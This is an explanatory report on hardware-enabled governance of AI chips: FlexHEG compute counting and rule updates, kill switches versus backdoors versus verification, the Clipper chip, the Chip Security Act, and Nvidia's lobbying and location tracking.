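### Linking the counts

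The interlock solves the problem of the 10,000 counters by sending a record with the data. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds, with a count for each. Before sending data to another chip, it sends this list. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and, for the others, keeps the higher count.

Take an exchange between two chips, A and B:

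| What happens | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

Both lists now add up to the correct total, 3,000. If each chip had kept only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its first 2,000 operations twice.

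In the 289-day run, each chip's list would grow to 10,000 entries, totaling almost 10²⁶ by the end. If the same chips trained a hundred separate models instead, chips working on different models would never appear on each other's lists, and each group's total would be about 10²⁴. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list for a million chips would take up 30 megabytes, so a list for 10,000 would take up about 300 kilobytes. A guarantee processor that enforced a limit could stop the chip when the total on its list reached that limit.

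A developer could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips so that the new lists start at zero, and loading the model back in as if it were ordinary training data. One remedy is to record a hash of all outside data and have an auditor confirm its source. Another is to delay the use of new data. If each run could use up to 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to be three months old, a developer who restarted ten times to reach 10²⁷ would need at least 30 months. The delay would also apply to an honest developer's new data, unless an auditor had approved it.

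All of this depends on each interlock having an accurate count of the operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne assume that it can get this count, perhaps from the chip's counters, the chip's power use or the instructions sent to the chip. If the chip can cause its own guarantee processor to record a false count, the lists will spread that count to every other device.

### Recognising the kind of work

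A rule might also cover what the calculations are for. Two governments might allow unlimited use of finished models but restrict training, or require a safety test before training continues. A guarantee processor could check communication, memory and power use for patterns typical of the restricted work, much as Nvidia's cards detected cryptocurrency mining. With either method, an owner can keep altering a forbidden program until it passes.

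Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the developer declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations and check that the results matched. To do this well, it would need roughly the power of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. The records would be much larger than the lists of counts. At 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, the 10,000 chips would produce about 2.5 petabytes in 289 days, so the processors would have to summarise the records as they went.

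This part of the design still needs the most research. Baker and colleagues list a closely related open problem, which is to show from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the work its owner claimed. Even with a solution, a device couldn't detect whether someone searching for a software flaw meant to repair it or exploit it. A developer might also train several smaller models separately and combine them elsewhere, so that no single certificate showed the full size of the system.

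### Who may change the rules

AI methods change quickly and a fixed rule would soon be out of date, so FlexHEG's rules are software. The device installs a new version only if enough approved parties have signed it. If six governments held keys and the device required four signatures, it would check each signature against its list of keys and accept the update once four different governments had signed. A small adjustment to a limit might need fewer signatures than a new kind of rule. An update can also change which parties are approved to sign later updates.

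Owners could ignore an update they disliked. This doesn't matter if the device only produces certificates, because each certificate shows which rules it refers to. To force an update, the designers would add an expiring licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months.

The power to approve changes can lie with anyone from the owner alone to a group of states. If only the owner has it, the device lets the owner prove claims it chooses to make. The owner could also make a commitment that it cannot cancel early, such as training nothing above 10²⁶ operations for a year. Other parties could verify that commitment before making their own. Owner-only approval requires the least trust from a country, but the country can let its commitment expire.

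A regulator with the power to set rules could require a licence for very large runs. It would also gain great influence over every company that depended on the chips. Requiring signatures from all or most of a group of governments to change the rules would make abuse harder, since no member could change them alone. A state might still feel that shared control of its computers infringes its sovereignty. If it can manufacture chips, it could also leave the agreement gradually by making chips without FlexHEG.

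Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting everyone's power with a baseline, a small set of uses that no update could remove. For example, a chip with an expired licence might still run in a small cluster or use an approved model. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because owners who benefited from the mistake could refuse the fix.

Rival states would also have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an open design that experts from each side review line by line. If that isn't enough, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. They suggest that using two processors might raise the added cost from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent. A side that hid a flaw in its own processor would not gain control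 of the device, but it could still lock the other side's chips by making the results differ.

### How close the designs are

By April 2025, one early FlexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing software that uses existing confidential computing to record how a model was trained. Neither approach combines a guarantee processor, an interlock and an enclosure.

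A year later, the survey of 20 mechanisms rated on-chip metering, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The ratings are based on published work, so they would not reflect anything a company had built in private, but they suggest that the 2025 designs had not yet led to a complete public demonstration.

The estimates of how long the work would take vary with how deeply the mechanism goes into the chip.

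| Source | What the estimate covers | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one FlexHEG version for existing chips | Under 2 years | Published research and talks with experts |
| Petrie and Aarne | Deploying FlexHEG through firmware or added parts, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Their own project plan |
| Petrie and Aarne | Building FlexHEG into new chips and waiting for them to replace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7–7.9 years | 1–4 years for new designs, plus 2.7–3.9 years for replacement |
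| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Developing on-chip mechanisms and deploying them widely | 5.5–8 years | CNAS's development estimate, plus 4 years for deployment |

None of these figures comes from a chip company's production schedule. The replacement time in the third row is the best supported, because it draws on data from the research institute Epoch AI about how quickly new Nvidia chips overtake old ones. The time needed for new designs is a rough guess, counted from when the manufacturer begins active work.

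Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. They thought outside researchers could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and the tasks they listed add up to at least 50 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. By their estimate, a fully funded project that started when they published the plan in April 2025 would have reached deployment between 2027 and 2029. They expected help from chip designers to speed up the work dramatically. Without it, outsiders could still build the enclosure, write an open design for the guarantee processor and test the counting method on a small cluster.

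## How a kill switch, a backdoor and a verification feature differ

A FlexHEG device could do nothing but issue certificates, or it could shut down a chip whose owner broke a rule. Opponents tend to call either version a kill switch or a backdoor, and supporters tend to call both verification. Four questions are more useful than the labels:

1. Does the owner know about the feature?
2. Who holds the keys that control it?
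3. What information leaves the chip?
4. Can anyone use the feature to stop the chip or slow it down?

A **verification feature** sends out an agreed report, such as the chip's identity or location. The chip's owner knows about the feature, nobody can use it to stop the chip, and it gives the report's recipient no control over the chip.

A **kill switch** lets someone stop a chip or make it too slow to be useful. It may be public or secret, and it can work without sending information off the chip. How much an owner should worry depends mostly on who controls the switch.

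A **backdoor** lets an outsider get past the owner's security to read data or take control. Most backdoors are secret, because owners would try to close any they knew about. But a government can announce one, as the United States did with the Clipper chip in 1993. A secret function that shuts down a chip remotely is both a backdoor and a kill switch.

### Six hard cases

| Feature | Does the owner know? | Who holds the keys? | What leaves the chip? | Who can stop the chip? | Best description |
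|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional location agent | Yes | The chip holds its own signing key | Identity, data for estimating location, readings on its condition | Nobody | Verification feature |
| The same agent as a condition of sale | Yes | The chip holds its own signing key | The same | Nobody, though the seller can refuse further sales | Compulsory verification feature |
| Expiring licence | Yes | The licensor | A random number, perhaps a record of use | The licensor, by not renewing | Kill switch with a delay |
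| Hidden remote-disable function | No | The maker, a government or an intruder | Possibly nothing | Whoever holds the keys | Backdoor and kill switch |
| Owner's emergency stop | Yes | The owner | Nothing | The owner | Kill switch in the owner's hands |
| Rules controlled by several states | Yes | The states, jointly | Certificates | Nobody or a group of states, depending on the rules | Either a verification feature or a kill switch |

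Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, began as an optional, read-only agent. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that Nvidia told Reuters that neither it nor any remote actor could disable its chips.

However, quite a lot of information leaves the server, including, according to Converge Digest, readings on power, temperature, networking and the links between chips. With several months of these readings, someone might be able to infer when a customer was training a large model without seeing its code. A service that only checked locations would need much less information.

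Nvidia made the agent compulsory for some foreign cloud companies in November 2026. This did not change the answers to the four technical questions, but it raised a fifth question, whether the owner can refuse. Nvidia could withhold future chips from a company that refused, but the chips the company had already installed would keep working. If Nvidia also withheld firmware updates, those chips would gradually become less secure.

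An expiring licence is harder to classify because its effect depends on how long it lasts and on what grounds the licensor can refuse to renew it. A licensor that decides to cut off a customer on day 5 of a 30-day licence has to wait 25 days, whereas a one-hour licence is very close to a remote off switch. A licensor that must renew unless a court finds that someone smuggled the chip has much less power than one that can refuse without giving a reason.

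If the network goes down, a chip that needs licence renewals eventually stops, unlike one that stops only on a remote command. An attack on the licensor could therefore shut down honest customers' chips. Renewing a 30-day licence on day 20 would give the licensor ten days to recover before any chips stopped.

A chip without a kill switch could gain one later through a firmware update. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so in principle it could write a version that would not run under certain conditions, though the customer would normally have to install it. An owner who wants lasting protection needs control over updates as well as a promise about the chip's current features.

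An owner's emergency stop, such as a control that slows down a misbehaving AI system, raises fewer trust problems because the owner can already cut the power. Renting chips complicates this, because to an AI developer, the cloud company's emergency stop is a kill switch that someone else controls. The cloud company could already turn off the servers, so the new control adds little to its power, but anyone who stole the key could use it too.

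When several states share control of chips, requiring more signatures protects owners from hasty stop commands but, if the chips need licence renewals, makes it easier to cut owners off by refusing to sign. Suppose six governments hold keys and any decision needs four signatures. Four governments would have to agree to send a stop command. But if the chips run on expiring licences, any three governments can stop them by refusing to sign a renewal.

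### The Chinese regulator's questions

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, treated tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same problem. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News.

According to TRT World, the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking on exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is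 not normally an administrative penalty under Chinese law.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. The regulator's notice contained no technical evidence that they did. Neither a proposal to require tracking in future nor Nvidia's ability to build it shows that the H20 already had it.

Still, a Chinese customer had no easy way to check Nvidia's denial. Outsiders can test whether a disclosed feature works as described, but to rule out a hidden one they would need to examine all of the chip's circuits and firmware, much of which Nvidia keeps confidential.

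### Nvidia's argument

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The statement begins with controls that can disable a chip remotely "without user knowledge and consent", which few people who propose chip features for AI safety would defend. The statement then concludes much more broadly that controls fixed in hardware are always a bad idea.

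Nvidia's first premise is that any such control is a vulnerability. It argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It compares a kill switch to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that researchers found in widely used CPUs. Governments and companies worked together to remove those flaws, and Nvidia argues that it would make no sense to add new ones on purpose.

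Nvidia's chips already contain powerful built-in controls, such as secure boot. Nvidia rightly treats signed firmware as protection, even though anyone who stole the signing key could do enormous damage. Spectre and Meltdown were accidental flaws, whereas engineers can design and test a deliberate control with attackers in mind. The useful comparison is therefore between the risk a particular control adds and its benefit.

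This reply works well for a signed report, which gives its recipient no way to change anything on the chip. It works less well for a kill switch, because even a well-tested one creates a new way to cause an outage. But Nvidia's lobbyists have also used the security argument against location tracking, warning congressional committee staff that it would create cyber vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost of reporting by Semafor. New software can contain bugs, but so can the monitoring agent that Nvidia now requires some customers to run.

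The next premise is that attackers would find and use the control. Nvidia writes that backdoors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It points out that its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

Attackers would find a public feature, since they could read about it. Cryptographers plan for this by designing systems that stay secure when an attacker knows everything except the key. The risk then depends on what an attacker could do with a stolen key. If chips obeyed a remote stop command, one key might shut them all down, which supports Nvidia's argument. If chips needed an expiring licence instead, a thief could issue false licences to keep smuggled chips running, but could not use the key to cancel an honest owner's licence. To stop that owner's chips, the attacker would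 have to block renewals until the licence ran out.

The proposals also cover fewer chips than Nvidia's examples suggest. Huizenga's June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. This would leave out the processor inside a typical hospital scanner, but not a data-centre chip that a hospital rents to analyse its scans.

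Finally, Nvidia argues that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and harm the American economy. This implies that customers would buy their chips elsewhere. The Chinese regulator's summons is the best evidence for this, because it came when tracking had only been proposed. A foreign government has good reason to avoid a chip that the U.S. government could turn off, however carefully engineers had protected the switch.

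Customers may still accept some features. Converge Digest reports that two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, used Fleet Intelligence before its general release and gave Nvidia feedback on it. If all American designers had to offer the same location check, buyers could avoid it only by turning to Chinese suppliers, so the customers most likely to reject it are those who already distrust the United States and have another source of chips.

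Nvidia anticipates the objection that phones already let their owners find or erase them remotely. It replies that these are optional software features the user controls, though its own Fleet Intelligence is now mandatory for some customers. It says a kill switch is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. The comparison fits a licence that a government can refuse to renew. A location check is closer to a dealer who can see where the car is but cannot stop it. Some drivers would object to that too, but on privacy grounds.

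### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's statement cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the government a way to listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

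By the four questions, the Clipper chip had a public backdoor. Buyers could know about it, the government held the keys, and investigators could get the contents of a call. It wasn't a kill switch, because nobody could use it to stop the chip.

Nvidia says security researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, its central store of keys was a weakness, and the backdoor made users lose confidence. All three points are relevant to AI chips, but the best-known flaw suggests a different danger from the one Nvidia emphasises. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the block of data investigators needed to identify the right key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit code, so a user could expect to find an acceptable forgery after about 65,000 tries. A call made with a forged block was still encrypted, but the government could not decrypt it.

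Blaze's attack let Clipper's own users escape the control, much as a smuggler might try to defeat a location check or a licence. It didn't let criminals listen to other people's calls. A mechanism on AI chips may likewise fail to restrict the people it targets while still burdening honest customers.

The comparison with Clipper fits an expiring licence fairly well, since an outside authority would again hold important keys and foreign buyers would have to trust it. Splitting control among several states would also resemble how Clipper's keys were split between two agencies, although rival governments would presumably watch each other more closely than two agencies of the same government would.

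The comparison with Clipper fits location verification poorly. A server that times a chip's signed reply doesn't need a copy of the chip's secret key, and it receives no information about the contents of the customer's work. Clipper's encryption method was also secret, whereas FlexHEG's designers want experts from rival states to examine everything.

Private buyers could also refuse Clipper and use other encryption. Few wanted it, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. An export rule would apply whether customers liked it or not, and the best AI chips have few good substitutes. Clipper's commercial failure is therefore weak evidence that customers would abandon Nvidia over a location check.

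### What the Chip Security Act does about kill switches

The original 2025 bill gave chip companies some reason to suspect that location checks would lead to further controls. Besides requiring the checks, it would have ordered a study of other mechanisms that could verify a chip's workload, reduce its performance or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

Huizenga's June 2026 text addresses this fear. Under one clause, the text may not be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

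Supporters sometimes overstate the clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The Foundation for American Innovation is more careful and says that the act does not call for them. Huizenga's wording would neither order the department to require a kill switch nor expressly forbid it from doing so.

Other parts of the text make such a requirement difficult. The initial mechanisms must help verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, which a kill switch does not do. The department would have more freedom when it later considered stronger mechanisms, because it could study any method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and it might try to include a licence among these. But it would also have to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks and study ways to stop people from disabling chips,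 so companies would have good grounds to object.

The clause would not limit the department's powers under other export laws or stop Congress from passing a stricter act later. Its wording could also change in the final defence bill.

### Representative Foster's licensing plan

The Chip Security Act could reveal that a chip was in the wrong country, but would leave it running. Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports from his interview with MIT Technology Review. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

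Well before this interview, the technology site Wccftech wrote in its coverage of Foster's original bill that he expected Nvidia to build a "kill switch" that would make chips useless in China. His new plan could also fit that description, but he has not said in these reports who would issue the licences, how long they would last or what information a chip would have to send.

If a chip needed a licence only when its owner first installed it, the licensor could block a smuggled chip but could not stop an approved one later. If the chip had to verify its licence every time it restarted, the licensor could cut off an existing customer at the next restart. Regular renewals would let the licensor cut off even chips that never restarted. The reports also leave open what "connect" means. A chip that could not join a network might still work alone, so the restriction would prevent large training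 runs but allow smaller jobs.

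## Whether chip companies gain by taking part

A location check or a licence takes engineers' time to build and may put off customers, so a chip company will want something in return. Supporters of hardware-enabled mechanisms think it would get plenty. Their argument has five premises:

1. Governments will restrict exports of chips they cannot verify.
2. They will let verified chips into more markets.
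3. Customers will pay for better security.
4. Companies that act early will shape the rules everyone else has to follow.
5. Taking part costs little compared with the sales at stake.

A company doesn't need all five to be true. If verified chips reached more markets, the extra sales could justify the work even if no customer paid more for security.

Opponents answer that foreign buyers would distrust the chips, rivals would take the orders, and a voluntary feature would soon become compulsory. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from Nvidia, which lobbied against new export rules in 2025 and by the end of November 2026 was requiring some of its customers to accept tracking.

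### What governments restrict

US export rules on AI chips depend mainly on how powerful a chip is and where it is going. The AI Overwatch Act, which may pass in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, takes the same approach. According to Eastland, it would stop sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Even a perfect location check would not make a Blackwell chip legal to sell there.

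The Trump administration has also loosened controls without asking for better verification. In May 2025 it reversed Biden-era limits on exports to many countries. That August it announced a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

The premise fits better in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where American companies can sell advanced chips but smugglers may send them on to China. The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for chips sent there. If it passes, companies will have to comply whether or not they expect to gain. The threat of restrictions gives them a reason to prepare, but not necessarily to do more than the law would require.

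### Whether verified chips reach more markets

Senator Tom Cotton presented the Chip Security Act as good for exports when he introduced it in May 2025. In his office's press release, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025), he said that with better security "we can continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The House bill, as published on congress.wiki, includes a prediction that security mechanisms could lead to more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" for partner countries. The prediction is in an introductory passage, which does not oblige the Commerce Department to approve more exports. Huizenga's June 2026 text would also have the department develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms.

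Two deals in the Gulf come closest to showing that the promise can work. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). The department did not say that these requirements involved any feature of the chips. The deals suggest that customers who accept oversight can get more chips. A location check might make that oversight cheaper, but no public evidence shows that one helped win these approvals.

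Permission to export does not guarantee sales either. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia ship its H200 chip to China. Two months later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. But by then it had stopped selling the H200 there and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. If that forecast is right, a security feature would have little effect on Nvidia's Chinese sales, and the argument would apply mostly to customers in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

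### A reward for secure chips

In December 2024, CNAS proposed making the reward explicit by exempting chips with agreed security features from new export restrictions. A designer that added the features would know that the next round of restrictions would not apply to its chips but might apply to a competitor's.

No government appears to have adopted the idea. BIS raised a similar one in its October 2023 call for proposals. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms but does not commit the government to lifting any other restriction. The closest arrangement is in BIS's November 2026 rule, which waives a new licence requirement for some US-headquartered companies that file monthly reports, but a company can file those reports whatever features its chips have.

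A designer would also have to believe the exemption would last. A major design change typically takes two to three years, so a designer that began in early 2027 would have its chip ready in 2029 or 2030, under a different president. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration dropped one set of worldwide limits, agreed to allow some sales to China for a share of the revenue, permitted a more powerful chip, and then tightened the rules on remote access.

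An exemption written into law would be safer than an agency's promise, though a later Congress could repeal it. Developing firmware is less risky because a company might finish it within a year. CNAS's bargain would therefore probably work best for firmware features and less well for new circuits, which companies need more encouragement to build.

### What customers will pay for

AI developers want to keep their models secret, which gives Nvidia a commercial reason to offer confidential computing. A feature that reports on the customer to somebody else is harder to sell. Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tracking service a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, which brings preferred access to its chips. Nvidia would not have needed this inducement if customers had been eager to pay for tracking.

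Honest cloud companies may still benefit from tracking, since they can show regulators that their chips are where they should be. Investors did not seem alarmed. Moran reported in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (2026) that shares in IREN and Nebius, two cloud companies that could be affected, rose about 9 percent after Nvidia made the service compulsory for some foreign customers. Other news may explain the rise, and IREN had already used the software before its general release. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that tracking would ruin these companies' business.

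In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that opposes a tracking mandate, acknowledges "valid commercial reasons" for companies to verify chip locations. But it argues that a government mandate would make foreign customers suspect that Washington controls American AI technology.

Customers may pay for security that protects them, and they may accept reporting that helps them get chips or permits. There is little sign so far that they will pay for the reporting itself.

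### Lobbying and early action

In 2025 Nvidia influenced export rules by opposing the GAIN AI Act, which would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia argued that the Act would restrict competition around the world and was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* described a fight between Nvidia and other companies, with whom the White House sided, and AI safety advocates and politicians hostile to China.

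That December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in Washington. Lawmakers left the bill out of the annual defence package, and Huang called their decision wise. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the bill, later questioned Huang at a hearing and accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill.

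The victory lasted about a year. Banks's next attempt became the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the best chips to Chinese customers, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have given those customers the lowest priority. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove provisions based on the new act from the defence bill, and sought changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which cites Politico. By early December the bills had changed very little.

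This somewhat supports the case for acting early. If Nvidia had offered a tested location check in 2025, it might have had more say over what Congress required in 2026. But no one can check this, and lobbying did win the company a year without the new limits.

Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia another chance to shape the rules. If the Commerce Department accepted the service's reports as proof of location, AMD would probably have to offer something similar, and Nvidia would know more than anyone else about how such a system works in practice. The department has not yet said what it would accept.

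Companies that sell location checks want to shape the rules too. In February 2026 the cybersecurity company GeoComply, which specialises in location data, and the nonprofit American Security Fund published a report urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. They predict that location verification would be the main way to comply, though the bill also allows physical inspections. They compare location verification with US sanctions enforcement, in which banks and cryptocurrency platforms have to know where their users are.

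GeoComply has an obvious interest in that outcome, since its page *Location verification for export controls* invites readers to contact its team about using its technology for semiconductors. Its technical claims may still be correct, but its support is weak evidence about whether chip designers would benefit. The method it describes needs a secret key inside the chip, so GeoComply could not replace the designer entirely. A designer that stayed out of the work might end up supporting another company's service.

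### The cost, including lost sales

Running a location check would cost a company like Nvidia very little. If Banks is right about the $5 million, Nvidia spent as much campaigning against a single bill as the location servers would cost to run for two years, at $2.5 million a year, the low end of IAPS's later estimate. In September 2026 the research centre CSET found that timed signals were the cheapest way to comply with the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

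New circuits could cost far more than a software location check, because they take up space on the chip that other circuits could use and can delay a product. It is reasonable to think that a chip company would gain by taking part in a software location check, but this is untested for more ambitious proposals such as FlexHEG, for which no chip company has published a cost estimate.

If a feature for checking chips' location works, a company may also learn that it has to stop selling to a good customer. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is under investigation over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, that links Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. That is 368 times the highest estimate of what location servers would cost for a year. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved that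 it smuggled anything. Losing a customer of that size could matter much more to Nvidia than the cost of checking where its chips are.

Turning away a doubtful customer would cost Nvidia less while chips are scarce, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand. The commercial case for verification may therefore be strongest in a shortage and weaken when chip companies are competing hard for buyers.

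If a company's chips reported their locations, it would also be harder for the company to claim that it didn't know about smuggling. Huang told senators that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). An honest company could use the location records to show that it acted quickly when a chip went missing.

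### The case for holding back

Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that the proposed measures, particularly mandatory tracking, would discourage export deals. Trade groups added that the measures would give Chinese competitors more of the world market, according to the Hindustan Times version of the article, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. These are forecasts by opponents of the measures, and an order that a foreign customer had cancelled because of tracking would be much better evidence.

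The Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia in 2025 gave companies a reason to worry. Huang has said that Chinese customers would not accept chips with deliberately reduced performance, and they might object just as strongly to chips that send information to the United States. But suspicion had not ended the trade, as buyers in China still spent $2.4 billion on Nvidia's less advanced chips in one quarter of 2026. That figure does not measure trust, because sales to China depend on politics in both countries.

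A chip designer that added a location check alone could lose customers to its rivals, but if the law required one from both Nvidia and AMD, a customer could not avoid it by switching between them. A designer that mainly feared its American competitors should therefore prefer a common rule to acting alone. Nvidia and AMD both sought changes to the Chip Security Act, so they probably have other worries, such as Chinese competition, lost sales or stricter controls later.

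The best-supported warning is that voluntary features become compulsory, as Fleet Intelligence did for some customers within a year. However, the Chip Security Act was introduced seven months before the software appeared, so withholding the software would not have stopped lawmakers from considering the idea.

Building the software hurt the industry politically by weakening its claim that tracking might be infeasible. A company that demonstrates a feature gives lawmakers evidence that they can require it. Researchers who ask a company for a joint prototype are asking it to take this risk, even if the prototype is cheap.

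### Cloud companies, laboratories and foundries

**Cloud companies** such as Amazon and Microsoft can add a security feature to the chips they design for themselves without risking chip sales, while Nvidia and AMD can lose a sale if a foreign buyer distrusts their chips. Cloud customers might even welcome the feature if it kept their data private.

They are also among Nvidia's largest customers, and both supported the GAIN AI Act. According to The Straits Times, the bill would have preserved their access to hardware ahead of Chinese rivals. A company can thus support a restriction on its supplier's exports for commercial reasons unrelated to AI safety. Tracking, however, could also affect chips that cloud companies send to their own sites abroad. According to the Hindustan Times, the new measures could hurt companies that are trying to build data centres overseas, including Microsoft and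 OpenAI. Such companies would presumably prefer a rule that let them vouch for their own data centres.

AI laboratories that design chips have a more direct reason to want safety features, because they would run their own models on the chips. In 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, called for safety features in the chips themselves. He pointed out that software safeguards assume people can always switch the hardware off, and he wanted the hardware to ensure that they can.

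There is no public evidence that OpenAI followed this advice in Jalapeño, its first chip. The launch announcement didn't mention security hardware, but companies often leave such details out. OpenAI's third chip will be a better test of whether Ho's view has influenced its designs.

A laboratory may want some features much more than others. An emergency stop or better protection for model weights would help it control its own systems. A signed record of how much training it had done would mainly help regulators and competitors check on it, so it has less reason to build one unless its rivals do too.

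**Foundries** earn money by making wafers, regardless of what the circuits on them do. TSMC would gain little from a location check in a customer's chip and could annoy the customer by pressing for one. It has a stronger interest in knowing who its customers are, because US rules require it to check and the Huawei case could lead to a large penalty. It might therefore welcome a chip identity that made its records easier to defend, while leaving everything else to the designer.

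### What changed Nvidia's conduct

US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Huang testified that he learned of an investigation that year. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said the listing followed blocked attempts to inspect some shipments. But in November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. About a year later he said Nvidia had counted all its chips in Megaspeed's deployments.

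In October 2026 Nvidia was still describing chip diversion as insignificant, according to Infobae. CNAS had estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips might provide up to 40 percent of China's computing power for training AI, a figure that GeoComply and the American Security Fund quote. Although 40 percent is the upper limit of an estimate, it differs greatly from Nvidia's description.

On 12 November Huang resigned after reports about his undisclosed personal ties to a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he described "sources of leakages" along the supply chain. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed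 had smuggled them.

The Justice Department now leads the investigation. It has subpoenaed Nvidia, but a person familiar with the matter said investigators do not view the company as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The suspicions about Megaspeed and the senators' accusations against Huang remain unproven.

The table sets Nvidia's main steps beside what was happening around it.

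| When | Pressure on Nvidia | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | The Chip Security Act reaches Congress; an investigation of Megaspeed is under way | Stopped selling to Megaspeed |
| July–August 2025 | The White House proposes exploring location checks; China's regulator asks about backdoors | Publicly rejected backdoors and kill switches |
| December 2025 | Congress considers the GAIN AI Act | Lobbied against it and introduced optional tracking |
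| September 2026 | The Senate's defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act | Lobbied for changes with AMD |
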